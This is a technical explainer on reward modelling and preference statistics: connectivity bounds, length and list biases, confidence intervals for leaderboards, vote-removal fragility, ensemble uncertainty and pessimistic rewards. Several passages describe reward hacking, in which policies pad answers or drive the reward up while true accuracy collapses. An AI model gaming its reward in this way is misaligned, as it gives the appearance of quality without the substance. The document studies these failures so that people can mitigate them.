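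A reward model also has to score responses unlike those in its training data. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, showed that a policy trained on the fitted scores can fail even in the simplest case, where the true reward is a weighted sum of known features and the Bradley-Terry fit converges to it. The policy may favor responses with high estimated scores in regions that the comparisons barely cover. Scoring such responses pessimistically gives better policies, under certain conditions on coverage.

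### Connectivity for a class of score functions

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, extended connectivity from graphs to reward models. Let $\mathcal H$ be the set of score functions that a model can represent, and let $f$ and $g$ be two of them. Write $\Delta f$ for the difference between the scores that $f$ gives to the two responses in a pair. The connectivity is

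$$\lambda_{\text{conn}}=\inf_{f,g\in\mathcal H}\ \frac{\mathbb E_{\text{train}}\big[(\Delta f-\Delta g)^2\big]}{\mathrm{Var}_{\text{test}}(f-g)}.$$

The numerator measures how much $f$ and $g$ disagree about the pairs in the training data, and the denominator measures how much they disagree about the responses to a typical test prompt. The denominator uses a variance within each prompt, so adding a constant to all the scores for one prompt doesn't change it. Connectivity is low when two score functions almost agree on every training comparison but differ considerably on the test responses, so the comparisons can't show which is right.

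When one prompt has $m$ responses, each response has its own free score, and the test treats all responses equally, the connectivity is $\lambda_{\text{conn}}=m\lambda_2$, where $\lambda_2$ is the spectral gap of the comparison graph with each link weighted by its share of the comparisons. In the earlier five-item example, the connectivity is 0.48 for the chain and 2.5 for the all-pairs design. Isolated pairs have a connectivity of zero.

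For a weighted sum of features, connectivity depends on the combination of features that varies least in the training pairs relative to the test responses. In matrix form,

$$\lambda_{\text{conn}}=\lambda_{\min}\big(\Sigma_{\text{test}}^{-1/2}\,\Sigma_{\text{train}}\,\Sigma_{\text{test}}^{-1/2}\big),$$

where $\Sigma_{\text{train}}$ averages the products of feature differences over the training pairs, $\Sigma_{\text{test}}$ is the covariance of the features among responses to the same test prompt, and $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue. Suppose the training pairs differ in accuracy as much as test pairs do, but only a tenth as much in formality. The squared differences in formality are then 1% as large, and learning its weight equally well takes about 100 times as many comparisons. If no training pair differs in formality, the connectivity is zero and no number of comparisons is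 enough.

Fifty thousand isolated pairs can therefore be well connected for a model with ten features, provided the pairs vary in every combination of those features. But enlarging $\mathcal H$ can only lower the connectivity, because it adds functions that might agree on the training pairs and disagree elsewhere. If a network is flexible enough to give every response an unrelated score, the connectivity is no higher than in the original graph of isolated pairs.

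### From connectivity to accuracy

Pukdee and colleagues define accuracy as the share of test pairs that the learned scores put in the same order as the true scores. They bound it in four steps.

1. With enough comparisons, the loss of the fitted model on new pairs of the training kind is close to the lowest possible. The remaining excess is larger for more flexible models.
2. Because the logistic loss is curved, a small excess loss means a small squared error in the score differences for those pairs. The curvature is the weight $p(1-p)$ from the circuit argument, so the bound is weaker when scores can be far apart.
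3. Dividing this error by $\lambda_{\text{conn}}$ limits the error on test pairs.
4. A pair stays in the right order if the error in its score difference is smaller than its true margin. The share of pairs with an error of at least $k$ is at most the mean squared error divided by $k^2$.

With high probability, and for every threshold $k>0$, this gives

$$\text{accuracy}\ \ge\ \Pr(\text{margin}\ge k)\;-\;\frac{C}{k^2\,\lambda_{\text{conn}}},$$

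where $C$ falls as comparisons accumulate and rises with the flexibility of the model. The result assumes that $\mathcal H$ contains the true score function, and the error bound has extra terms if it doesn't.

For example, suppose 90% of test pairs have a margin of at least 1, and the theory limits the mean squared error to 0.04. The accuracy is then at least 0.90 − 0.04 = 86%. If all margins were half as large and the error stayed the same, the guarantee would fall to 74%. If the connectivity were instead ten times lower, the error limit would rise to 0.4, and the guarantee for the same margin threshold of 1 would be 50%, no better than guessing.

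### Experiments with known scores

Pukdee and colleagues first tested these ideas on artificial data. Each of 16 items served as both a prompt and a response, and a small neural network defined the true score of every prompt-response combination. They trained a network of the same design on simulated comparisons and checked how many of all possible pairs it ordered correctly.

One experiment on margins replaced the true scores with evenly spaced ones in the same order, which widened the narrowest gaps. Accuracy rose substantially when there were few comparisons, but the advantage shrank with more data. Accuracy improved most on the pairs with the smallest original margins.

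They then kept the true scores fixed and changed which responses judges would reject. A response $y$ appeared as the rejected one with probability proportional to $e^{\alpha r^*(x,y)}$, where $r^*$ is the true score. Negative values of $\alpha$ favour low-scoring ("easy") rejected responses, and positive values favour high-scoring ("hard") ones. For the Bradley-Terry fit to recover the same scores each time, the preferred responses must appear with probability proportional to $e^{(\alpha+1)r^*(x,y)}$, so changing $\alpha$ shifts them too.

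| $\alpha$ | Responses that appear most | Connectivity |
|---|---|---|
| −16 | The worst | 0.03 |
| −4 | Poor ones | 0.96 |
| −0.5 | The whole range | 3.97 |
| 0 | The whole range, leaning towards good ones | 3.28 |
| 4 | Good ones | 0.49 |
| 16 | The best | 0.006 |

Among the values tested, connectivity was highest at −0.5, where the preferred and rejected responses lean equally far in opposite directions. At both extremes, most responses rarely appear in comparisons, and accuracy was poor. Both answers are bad at the "easy" extreme, so the poor accuracy there doesn't show that it is harmful to pair a good answer with an obviously bad one, which is what "easy" usually means.

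In these experiments, low connectivity reliably went with low accuracy, but high connectivity didn't guarantee high accuracy. The theory explains why accuracy can be low despite high connectivity, since narrow margins or too few comparisons can still make the ranking wrong. It doesn't prove that low connectivity leads to failure. Low connectivity means that the comparisons can't distinguish between some pair of score functions, but the true scores may be far from both. The observed link between low connectivity and failure therefore might not hold elsewhere.

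Another experiment multiplied the true scores by various factors, then searched for the mix of rejected responses that maximises connectivity. A larger factor widens the margins but concentrates the preferred responses on a few high scorers, which lowers connectivity. The search always raised connectivity, but it improved accuracy only when the factor was large, because with a small factor the margins were too narrow for better connectivity to help. The search also needs the true scores, which in practice the reward model is supposed to learn.

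### Four real datasets

For a more realistic test, Pukdee and colleagues trained four reward models, each on 10,000 pairs from a different dataset. Each model computed a response's score as a weighted sum of the numbers in its embedding from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight language model, and only the weights were trained. Two of the datasets, HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, emphasise safety, while SHP comes from Reddit discussions and UltraFeedback covers general instructions. They tested all four models on UltraFeedback pairs.

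For this test they redefined connectivity, replacing the variance in the denominator with the average squared disagreement on the actual test pairs.

| Training data | Average learned margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy on UltraFeedback pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

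SHP had smaller margins than the two safety datasets, but better connectivity and higher accuracy. UltraFeedback had less connectivity than SHP but larger margins, and it did best. Pukdee and colleagues conclude that a reward model needs both connectivity and large margins.

The evidence for that conclusion is thin. UltraFeedback has an advantage on its own test pairs, so its accuracy doesn't show that it is the best training data in general. Another reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, supplied the test labels, so "accuracy" means agreement with that model. It is built on the same family of language models as the embeddings, so the two may share weaknesses. The margins in the table come from the learned scores, whereas the theorem uses the true ones. HH-RLHF also did better than PKU-SafeRLHF on both margin and connectivity but wasn't more accurate, though the difference in accuracy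 is small enough to be due to chance.

By the revised definition, connectivity equals 1 when training and test pairs come from the same distribution, so UltraFeedback should score close to 1. Its measured value is 0.0009, lower than SHP's. This may be because a smallest eigenvalue is hard to estimate from limited data when the embedding has thousands of dimensions. If so, the values may be useful for spotting large differences between datasets, but their absolute size means little.

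Most reward models also train the underlying language model, so they can fit a much larger class of score functions. Low connectivity for a weighted sum of features is therefore a bad sign for the larger model too, but high connectivity does not rule out problems in the larger model.

### How shared features spread mistakes

Features can spread mistakes as well as information from one response to another. Suppose the longer response in a pair is better 70% of the time, because thorough answers tend to be long. Judges pick the better response 80% of the time, regardless of which response is longer. The reward model has one feature that identifies the better response 80% of the time, with errors unrelated to length, and another that records which response is longer.

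With unlimited data, Bradley-Terry regression gives the quality feature a weight of 0.69 and length a weight of 0.37. If two responses are equal on the quality feature, the model predicts that the longer one wins 59% of the time. This is correct for pairs like those in the training data, because the quality feature is imperfect and length provides additional evidence of quality. But if a policy learns to pad its answers, length stops being evidence of quality, and the model still gives the padded answers higher scores.

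*Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) analyses this problem for DPO with a simplified policy, where training again reduces to logistic regression on feature differences. The paper shows that an irrelevant feature can gain weight if preferred responses have more of it on average, or if it correlates with features that matter. More comparisons from the same source don't remove that weight.

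However, the theorem treats the averages and the correlations as if they were unrelated. If judges' choices followed the Bradley-Terry model and the features captured everything that judges care about, the two effects would cancel. In the example, a perfect quality feature would get a weight of 1.39 and length a weight of zero. Length gains a lasting weight when the features measure quality imperfectly or when judges favour longer answers.

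As a remedy, Moya and colleagues propose training on ties, pairs of equally good responses that differ in irrelevant ways. Suppose we add one tie for every ordinary comparison in the example, using responses that are equal on the quality feature but differ in length. The weight of length falls from 0.37 to 0.17, while the weight of the quality feature rises slightly, to 0.72. When the budget allows only a few ties, *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) proposes choosing those that should most reduce reliance on irrelevant features.

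Real reward models show similar problems. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, used a language model to rewrite answers so that they were longer, more list-like, fuller of jargon, more flattering or vaguer, with as few other changes as possible. They tested four reward models and three AI judges on these rewrites. The models preferred the longer version 60.1% of the time, and across all five features they disagreed with the majority of human judges in 39.4% of cases. On average, having more of a feature correlated at −0.12 with human choices but +0.36 with a strong reward model's choices.

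Some of the bias seems to come from the training data. In a sample of 2,500 pairs from the data behind the four reward models, people chose the response with a list in 65.5% of the pairs where only one response had one. The tested models scored the list version higher 89.5% of the time. This increase can occur even if a reward model has learned people's preferences correctly, because a small bonus for lists puts the list ahead in every pair that is otherwise equal. A preference for lists isn't necessarily a mistake, since the human judges in the experiment liked them too, and the reward models' preferences differed from people's least often on this feature, in about 15% of cases.

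The direction of a bias depends on the data. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) found that standard reward models gave lower scores to longer answers on maths problems. Removing all influence of length can also do harm. According to evidence collected in *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), two ways of correcting for length lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people prefer the longer answer. *One Bias After Another* (2026) therefore uses a narrower goal in its tests on maths problems, that length shouldn't change the score when correctness stays the same.

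## How uncertain are the scores?

If judges repeated all their comparisons, the fitted scores would come out slightly differently. A *confidence interval* measures this *sampling error*. A 95% interval is calculated so that, if the whole exercise were repeated many times, 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. The interval doesn't show whether the order of two items depends on a handful of judgments out of tens of thousands. It also doesn't show whether the Bradley-Terry model is wrong, in which case more data would only narrow the interval around the wrong score.

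In the earlier example with three answers, the fitted chance of A beating C was 80%, but the observed rate was 73%. With 30 comparisons per pair, the 95% interval for that chance runs from 67% to 89%, which includes the observed rate. With 30,000 comparisons per pair and the same proportions, the fitted chance is still 80%, but the interval shrinks to about 79.6% to 80.4%, and the observed rate is far outside it.

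The usual formulas also assume that the judgments are independent. If one visitor casts fifty votes that all reflect the same quirk, the interval is too narrow.

### Intervals for a score, a gap and a rank

The usual 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. For the gap between two items, the standard error is the square root of their effective resistance. Alternatively, the *bootstrap* randomly draws as many votes as the dataset contains, with replacement, and refits the scores. Repeating this hundreds of times shows how much the scores vary. LMArena replaced the bootstrap with a closed-form calculation when it rewrote its ranking software, and this helped make the software over 30 times faster.

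The interval for a single score depends on where the zero is set. In the earlier all-pairs design with five items and 400 comparisons, each score has a standard error of 0.13 if the scores sum to zero. If one item is instead fixed at zero, its score has no error and the other four have standard errors of 0.20. The gap between any two items has a standard error of 0.20 under either choice, so its interval is the safer basis for comparing them.

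Ranks need a further step. In November 2025 Arena began to publish a *rank spread* for each model $M$, calculated from all the models' intervals:

$$\text{best rank}=1+\#\{\text{other models whose lower end is above }M\text{'s upper end}\}$$

$$\text{worst rank}=1+\#\{\text{other models whose upper end is above }M\text{'s lower end}\}$$

$M$'s best rank is the rank it would have if its true score were at the top of its interval and every other model's were at the bottom. Its worst rank is the rank it would have if the reverse were true. Here is an example with four models.

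| Model | Score | 95% interval | Arena's rank spread | Ranks from the intervals for gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1500 | 1494–1506 | 1–2 | 1 |
| B | 1492 | 1487–1497 | 1–3 | 2–3 |
| C | 1485 | 1477–1493 | 2–3 | 2–3 |
| D | 1470 | 1466–1474 | 4 | 4 |

B could rank first because no other interval lies entirely above B's. It could also rank third because the intervals of A and C both extend above the lower end of B's.

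Arena counts two models as tied if their rank spreads overlap. By that rule A and C are tied, although A's whole interval is above C's. Two models' scores may differ significantly even when their intervals overlap, as A's and B's do. If the errors in those two scores are independent, the interval for the gap between them is 8 ± √(6² + 5²), or 0.2 to 15.8 points, which excludes zero. The last column of the table shows the result of this test for every pair.

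However, neither method accounts for the number of models. If each of 427 models has a 95% interval, on average about 21 of the intervals will miss the true score. Recent papers such as *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) therefore widen the intervals for the gaps between scores, so that all of them contain the true gaps at once with 95% probability. If $a$ of a model's rivals are clearly above it and $b$ are clearly below, its rank among $n$ models is between $1+a$ and $n-b$. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) explains that whenever all these intervals contain the true gaps, every range of ranks is correct too. In the example, a standard correction makes each of the six intervals 35% wider, and A and B become indistinguishable again. *Low Rank for Rank* (2026) uses such ranges to sort models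 into those certainly in the top $K$, those certainly outside it, and those that could be either.

### Ratings with an uncertainty attached

The statistician Mark Glickman considers it Elo's fundamental weakness that it treats all ratings as equally precise, as Glickman (2000) writes in *The Glicko-2 System for Rating Players in Head-to-Head Competition*. His original Glicko system gives each player a rating $r$ and a *rating deviation* RD. Together they describe a normal distribution for the player's strength, with RD as its standard deviation. After a game, the system updates both numbers:

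$$\frac{1}{RD_{\text{new}}^2}=\frac{1}{RD^2}+q^2g^2E(1-E),\qquad r_{\text{new}}=r+q\,g\,RD_{\text{new}}^2\,(\text{result}-E).$$

Here $E$ is the expected result, and $q=\ln(10)/400$ converts to the chess scale. The factor $g$ is close to 1 if the opponent's rating is precise and smaller if it is uncertain. The term $q^2g^2E(1-E)$ is the information from the game, where $E(1-E)$ corresponds to the earlier weight $p(1-p)$.

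Suppose a newcomer with an RD of 350 beats an established player with an RD of 50, and both are rated 1500. The newcomer gains 175 points, and their RD falls to 248. The established player loses only 5 points and keeps an RD of about 50. Elo with $K=20$ would move both ratings by 10 points.

Uncertainty also grows with time. After each rating period, the original system replaces RD with $\sqrt{RD^2+c^2}$, up to a maximum of 350, as *glicko boost* describes. With $c=63$, an established player's rating becomes as uncertain as a newcomer's after about 30 periods without play. Glicko-2 adds a third number, the volatility, which makes RD grow faster for players with erratic results.

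TrueSkill, which Microsoft developed for online games on Xbox Live, applies the same idea to teams and games with many players. A newcomer's skill has a mean $\mu$ of 25 and a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 8.3. In each game, a player's performance is their skill plus random noise, and the better performance wins. After the game, TrueSkill computes the distribution of each player's skill given the result, and replaces it with a normal distribution that has the same mean and variance.

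In TrueSkill, if one newcomer beats another in a game without draws, the winner's mean rises to 29.2, the loser's falls to 20.8, and both standard deviations fall to 7.2. Leaderboards traditionally rank players by $\mu-3\sigma$, so that nobody reaches the top through a few lucky games. This score starts at 0 and becomes 7.6 for the winner and −0.8 for the loser.

Both systems save computation by storing a separate uncertainty for each player, but this ignores errors that players share. In a barbell graph, games within a group reduce every member's deviation, which can make a comparison between the groups look much more precise than it is.

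### Two votes out of 57,477

How few votes would one have to remove to change a leaderboard's top model? Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) developed a fast way to find out in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*. Testing every possibility is impractical, because there are 1.65 billion ways to remove just two votes from a dataset of 57,477. They instead estimate the effect of each vote separately. For a vote between models $a$ and $b$, removing it changes the gap between models $i$ and $j$ by approximately

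$$-(y-p)\,(e_i-e_j)^\top L_w^{\dagger}\,(e_a-e_b),$$

where $y$ is 1 if $a$ won and 0 if $b$ won, and $p$ is the fitted probability that $a$ wins. The factor $y-p$ is larger for a more surprising result. In the electrical picture, the rest is the voltage between $a$ and $b$ when one amp flows from $i$ to $j$, so votes that involve $i$ or $j$ usually matter most.

To test whether the set of top $k$ models is stable, the method pairs each of them with each model outside the top $k$, starting with the pairs whose scores are closest. For each pair, it removes the votes that do most to preserve the current order, then refits all the scores. Because of this refit, every change it reports is real. It can miss other changes, because some votes have a large effect only when removed together.

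| Dataset | Judges | Comparisons | Removals that change the leader | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Public | 57,477 | 2 | 0.003% |
| Chatbot Arena | AI | 49,938 | 9 | 0.02% |
| Vision Arena | Public | 29,845 | 28 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena | Public | 10,501 | 18 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | Public | 24,469 | 61 | 0.25% |
| Men's tennis | – | 278 | 6 | 2.2% |
| MT-bench | Experts | 3,355 | 92 | 2.7% |

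On Chatbot Arena, removing two votes made the top two models, both versions of GPT-4, swap places. In both votes, a visitor had preferred a much weaker model's answer to GPT-4's. One question was about making Python packages and the other about programming projects for a student's CV. When Huang and colleagues showed the answers to GPT-5.1, it rated GPT-4's clearly better both times.

Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench's greater stability may be due to its 80 carefully designed questions and its judges, who were mostly graduate students. MT-bench also compares only six models, so its leader may have been further ahead. The size of the lead does affect stability. When Huang and colleagues deleted every Chatbot Arena vote involving the second-placed model, changing the leader required removing 38 votes instead of two. Without the models in places two to five, it required removing 63.

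### Is worst-case removal a fair test?

Huang and colleagues also ran 100 trials in which they removed a random 1% of the Chatbot Arena votes, and the leader stayed first in 77. Removing 1% of votes at random typically changes the gap between two models' scores by a tenth of its standard error, so a lead that disappears in 23% of trials must be only about 0.07 standard errors. An ordinary confidence interval for the gap would already have shown that the top two models were indistinguishable.

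But targeted removal can also overturn a statistically significant lead. If two models have 2,000 comparisons each, with an average weight $p(1-p)$ of 0.2, the standard error of their gap is about 12 points on the chess scale. Deleting a loss that had only a 10% chance of happening raises the trailing model's score by about 0.4 points. A lead of two standard errors therefore disappears after about 60 such deletions, roughly 0.1% of a dataset the size of Chatbot Arena's.

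With 100 times as many votes, overturning a lead of two standard errors would take ten times as many deletions, but they would be only a tenth as large a share of the votes. The percentages therefore make large datasets look more fragile than small ones. The tennis ranking looks robust because changing it takes 2.2% of the matches, which is only six.

These results don't measure the probability that a ranking is wrong, because no natural process deletes only the votes that favour one model. Deleting the influential votes wouldn't improve a ranking either, since upsets are evidence too. However, the bootstrap treats votes as independent draws from a target population, and Huang and colleagues point out that real votes often aren't, because the same or similar people may judge many prompts. If a few unusual votes decide which model ranks first, a slightly different group of voters could change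 the result. Their method also identifies the influential votes so that people can read them.

Taking confidence intervals into account makes a ranking harder to change, but not always by much. With Arena's earlier interval-based ranks, 29 removals changed which models shared first place on Chatbot Arena. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) used a stricter criterion, requiring the lower-ranked model's interval to end up wholly above the other's. Meeting it took about 13 times as many changes on average. The number of removals rose from 2 to 19 for the models ranked 22nd and 23rd on Chatbot Arena, and from 3 to 342 for those ranked 12th and 13th on WebDev Arena.

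### Uncertainty about a single response

A standard reward model outputs a score with no standard error. A predicted win rate near 50% could mean that judges disagree about the two responses, or that the training data included too few similar responses to predict which one judges would prefer. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares several ways to measure the second kind of uncertainty.

The most common way to estimate a score's uncertainty is with an *ensemble*. Developers train several reward models that differ in their random starting weights, and sometimes in their training data. They use the mean of the models' scores as the reward and the standard deviation as its uncertainty. To save computation, the models often share one language model and differ only in a small final part. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) put ten small scoring layers on a single frozen model. A related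 method, *Monte Carlo dropout*, gets several scores from one network by randomly switching off parts of it.

The zero point is arbitrary, so the spread in ensemble members' scores can overstate their disagreement. If one of two members scores every response 5 points higher than the other, they agree on every gap between responses, but their scores for each response have a standard deviation of 3.5. *RewardUQ* therefore adds a penalty during training that keeps each member's scores centred near zero.

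A *Bayesian last layer* needs only one model. It treats the language model's embedding $z$ of a response as fixed and puts a normal distribution on the weights that turn the embedding into a score. The uncertainty of the score is

$$u=\sqrt{z^\top H^{-1}z},\qquad H=\sum_{\text{pairs}}p(1-p)\,(z^+-z^-)(z^+-z^-)^\top+\lambda I,$$

where $z^+$ and $z^-$ are the embeddings of the preferred and rejected responses, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the regularisation. If every response had its own separate feature, $H$ would be the weighted Laplacian plus $\lambda I$, so this formula extends effective resistance to shared features. Responses are uncertain if they differ from the rest in ways that the training pairs don't. The calculation takes the embedding for granted, so it ignores any error in how the language model represents the text.

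### How well calibrated are reward models?

A reward model is *calibrated* if the responses it gives a 70% chance of winning a comparison win 70% of the time. *RewardUQ* trained several kinds of reward model on preference data and tested them on RewardBench, a standard set of comparisons. For two representative base models, predicted and actual win rates differed by less than 10 percentage points on average with every method of estimating uncertainty.

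The upper and lower bounds on the win rates looked even better, with an average error below one percentage point. But this measure counts an error only when the actual rate falls outside the bounds, so very wide bounds would get a perfect score. *RewardUQ* therefore also rewards methods for confidence when they are right and penalises it when they are wrong. No method was consistently best on this combined score. The size of the base model and its previous training mattered more than the choice of method. Bayesian last layers and ensembles of small final networks did much better on base models that had already been extensively trained as reward models. Larger models brought diminishing returns, which the paper attributes to overconfidence.

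*Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) found a strong but imperfect correlation between reward models' calibration and their accuracy on a benchmark, so a more accurate model isn't necessarily better calibrated. Calibration on benchmark pairs doesn't guarantee calibration on the unusual responses that a policy may discover during training, and *RewardUQ* did not test its methods in reinforcement learning.

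### Why ensemble members make the same mistakes

Averaging removes only the errors that members don't share. If each of $J$ members has an error with variance $\sigma^2$, and the average correlation between two members' errors is $\rho$, the variance of the average error is

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac1J+\frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho\right).$$

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) restates this as an effective number of judges, $J/(1+(J-1)\rho)$, for an ensemble of $J$ members with correlation $\rho$ between them. With a correlation of 0.5, five members are equivalent to 1.7 independent ones, and no number of members is equivalent to more than two. High correlations are likely when members share training data or a base model. For example, members that learned from judges who favour long answers will all favour long answers.

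Disagreement between members can't reveal an error they all share. Afrin and Shihab prove this with a simple substitution. If each member's score is a response's true quality plus an error, then lowering the true quality by one point and raising every member's error by one point leaves all the scores unchanged. Detecting shared errors therefore requires outside evidence, such as a program that checks whether answers are correct. One stronger AI judge isn't enough as the standard, because its own errors look like errors that all the members share. Two standards with independent errors solve this problem.

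In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), researchers trained a language model on combined rewards from several evaluators. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, rose and then fell while the reward kept rising. Accuracy had collapsed in the same way with a single evaluator, although the ensemble's reward was smoother. Ensembles still help when their members' errors differ. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that a policy's gains under a reward model carry over to the true reward if the two rewards are close enough on average. Averaging the scores of several reward models can help to achieve this.

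### Using a lower bound as the reward

Methods often apply the pessimism that Zhu and colleagues studied by replacing the score $r$ with a lower confidence bound, $r-\lambda u$, where $u$ is the estimated uncertainty and $\lambda$ sets the degree of caution. Others use the lowest score in an ensemble or subtract a multiple of the variance.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive several of these rules from one formula. They imagine an adversary who can shift the distribution of possible rewards for a response downwards but pays a cost, equal to $\beta$ times the KL divergence, for departing from the original distribution. The worst reward the adversary can achieve is

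$$\tilde r=-\beta\log\mathbb E\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big].$$

This value approaches the mean reward when $\beta$ is large and the lowest possible reward when $\beta$ is small. If the rewards are normally distributed, it equals the mean minus $1/(2\beta)$ times the variance. Hahami and colleagues use the same $\beta$ as in the RLHF penalty for simplicity, though the two values could differ.

Suppose eight of ten ensemble members give a response a score of 2, and the other two give it −1. The mean is 1.4.

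| $\beta$ | Exact formula | Mean minus variance/$2\beta$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.32 | 1.32 |
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| 0.1 | −0.84 | −6.6 |

If all ten members scored a second response at 1, it would rank below this one by the mean but above it with $\beta=1$. The second response is the better choice only if the two dissenters have spotted a real flaw in the first. At $\beta=0.1$, the normal approximation gives the first response a reward far below any member's score.

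Small ensembles also give poor estimates of uncertainty. Hahami and colleagues note that with five members, the estimated variance has a typical error of 71%. If the true standard deviation is 0.3 and $\beta=0.1$, the penalty should be 0.45, but estimates will commonly range from 0.13 to 0.77. Under the optimal policy, a penalty of 0.13 makes a response about 4 times less likely, while a penalty of 0.77 makes it about 2,000 times less likely.

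A lower bound can nevertheless improve results considerably. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) trained a small network to predict a reward model's internal features on typical answers. They used its prediction error, which is larger for unusual answers, as the uncertainty. A language model generated up to 512 answers to each question, and the highest-scoring one counted as its answer. The table shows accuracy with 512 answers and, in brackets, the best accuracy at any number of answers.

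| Test | Reward alone | Reward minus penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5% (79.3%) | 81.1% (82.6%) | 80.3% (81.3%) |
| MATH-500 (harder maths) | 8.5% (11.5%) | 10.1% (12.3%) | 11.9% (13.6%) |
| BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning) | 1.7% (17.3%) | 11.0% (18.5%) | 22.1% (22.9%) |

On GSM8K, the penalty prevented most of the decline and also raised the peak. On the other two tests, choosing answers by typicality alone worked better than combining typicality with the reward model. The reward model was evidently unreliable there, so much of the benefit came from relying on it less. The strength of the penalty also matters. In a separate run on GSM8K, final accuracy was 72.5% with a penalty weight of 0.2 and 81.0% with a weight of 0.8.

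A penalty on unusual answers also applies to unusually good ones. Yu and colleagues criticise an earlier method for keeping the chosen answers close to the model's typical output whether or not the reward model was likely to be wrong about them. Their own penalty is more selective, but it still depends on how unfamiliar an answer is to the reward model. It may heavily penalise a correct proof that takes an unexpected route and barely penalise a padded answer in a familiar style.

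## Which pairs should be judged, by whom and how often?

Developers who build a preference dataset on a fixed budget have to decide which models write the responses, which pairs to compare, who judges them, and how many judges see each pair. According to *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), labelling a pair takes between ten seconds and five minutes and costs $0.10 to $0.70, so $10,000 buys roughly 14,000 to 100,000 labelled pairs.

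### Close pairs and wrong labels

Judges make more mistakes when two responses are close in quality. Sun and colleagues calculated how many labels will be right overall. Let $\Delta$ be the true score gap between two responses, and suppose a judge picks the better one with probability $\sigma(\beta|\Delta|)$, where $\beta$ is the judge's skill. A judge with $\beta=0$ guesses, and one with a very large $\beta$ is almost always right. If the gaps between random pairs follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $s$, the share of correct labels is

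$$\mathbb E\big[\sigma(\beta s\,|Z|)\big],\qquad Z\sim\mathcal N(0,1).$$

| Skill × spread of gaps ($\beta s$) | Correct labels |
|---|---|
| 1 | 67.5% |
| 1.41 | 72.5% |
| 2 | 77.8% |
| 3.16 | 84.3% |

(Sun and colleagues describe the spread as the spread of single scores, but their figures match their formula only if it is the spread of the gaps.) Doubling the judge's skill has the same effect as doubling the spread. So a team that can't find better judges can get cleaner labels by collecting more varied responses.

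But the most informative labels are also the noisiest. As in the circuit argument, a label's information about the score gap is $p(1-p)$, which is highest for an even match, where the judge is as likely to be wrong as right. The Bradley-Terry fit allows for these errors because it uses win rates and doesn't require every label to be correct.

Shared features change the calculation. If two responses differ by $x$ on a feature with weight $w$, comparing them gives $x^2p(1-p)$ units of information about $w$, where $p=\sigma(wx)$. The following values are for $w=1$.

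| Difference in the feature | Better response wins | Information about the gap | Information about the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2.4 | 92% | 0.08 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 99% | 0.01 | 0.17 |

The best pair for learning a single feature's weight is one that the better response wins about 92% of the time. Near-identical responses are almost useless, even though the result is uncertain, because they barely differ in the feature. With several features, two responses can have similar scores but very different features. If one answer is accurate but rude and the other is polite but wrong, judges' choices show how much they value accuracy relative to politeness.

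Irrelevant influences also affect close pairs the most. Suppose judges unconsciously add 0.2 to the longer response's score. That raises its win rate by 5 percentage points if the two responses are equally good, but by only 1.4 points if the longer one is already ahead by 2.4.

Sun and colleagues tested close pairs by ranking ten responses to each prompt and comparing only the two in the middle. Reward models trained on these pairs often failed to pick better responses. The average gap between responses was similar in randomly chosen pairs, so ordinary datasets may have the same weakness.

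### Selecting pairs by design

In *active learning*, the current reward model helps decide which pairs to label next. *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) uses *D-optimal design*, a method from classical statistics. Let $\mathcal I(C)$ be the matrix $H$ from the Bayesian last layer, calculated from a set $C$ of pairs without regularisation. A D-optimal design maximises the determinant of $\mathcal I(C)$, which minimises the volume of the region where the true weights probably lie. Each round has four steps.

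1. Draw 500 prompts with ten responses each, and put 20,000 of the possible pairs in a pool.
2. Use the current reward model to compute the features and predicted win rates.
3. Choose a batch of 125 to 1,000 pairs that makes the determinant approximately as large as possible.
4. Have the batch labelled, retrain the reward model on all the labels so far, and start again.

Nobody can check every possible batch, so the third step uses a shortcut. It starts with the whole pool and calculates how much the determinant would change if each pair counted slightly more. This ranks the pairs by

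$$\hat p(1-\hat p)\,(z_1-z_2)^\top\,\mathcal I(\text{pool})^{-1}\,(z_1-z_2),$$

where $z_1$ and $z_2$ are the features of the two responses and $\hat p$ is the predicted win rate. The batch consists of the pairs with the highest values. The part after $\hat p(1-\hat p)$ plays the role of effective resistance. The method therefore favours pairs whose score gap the rest of the pool would leave uncertain, unless the result is a foregone conclusion. A pair with many near-copies in the pool ranks low. But the shortcut values each pair separately, so two near-copies can still end up in the same batch.

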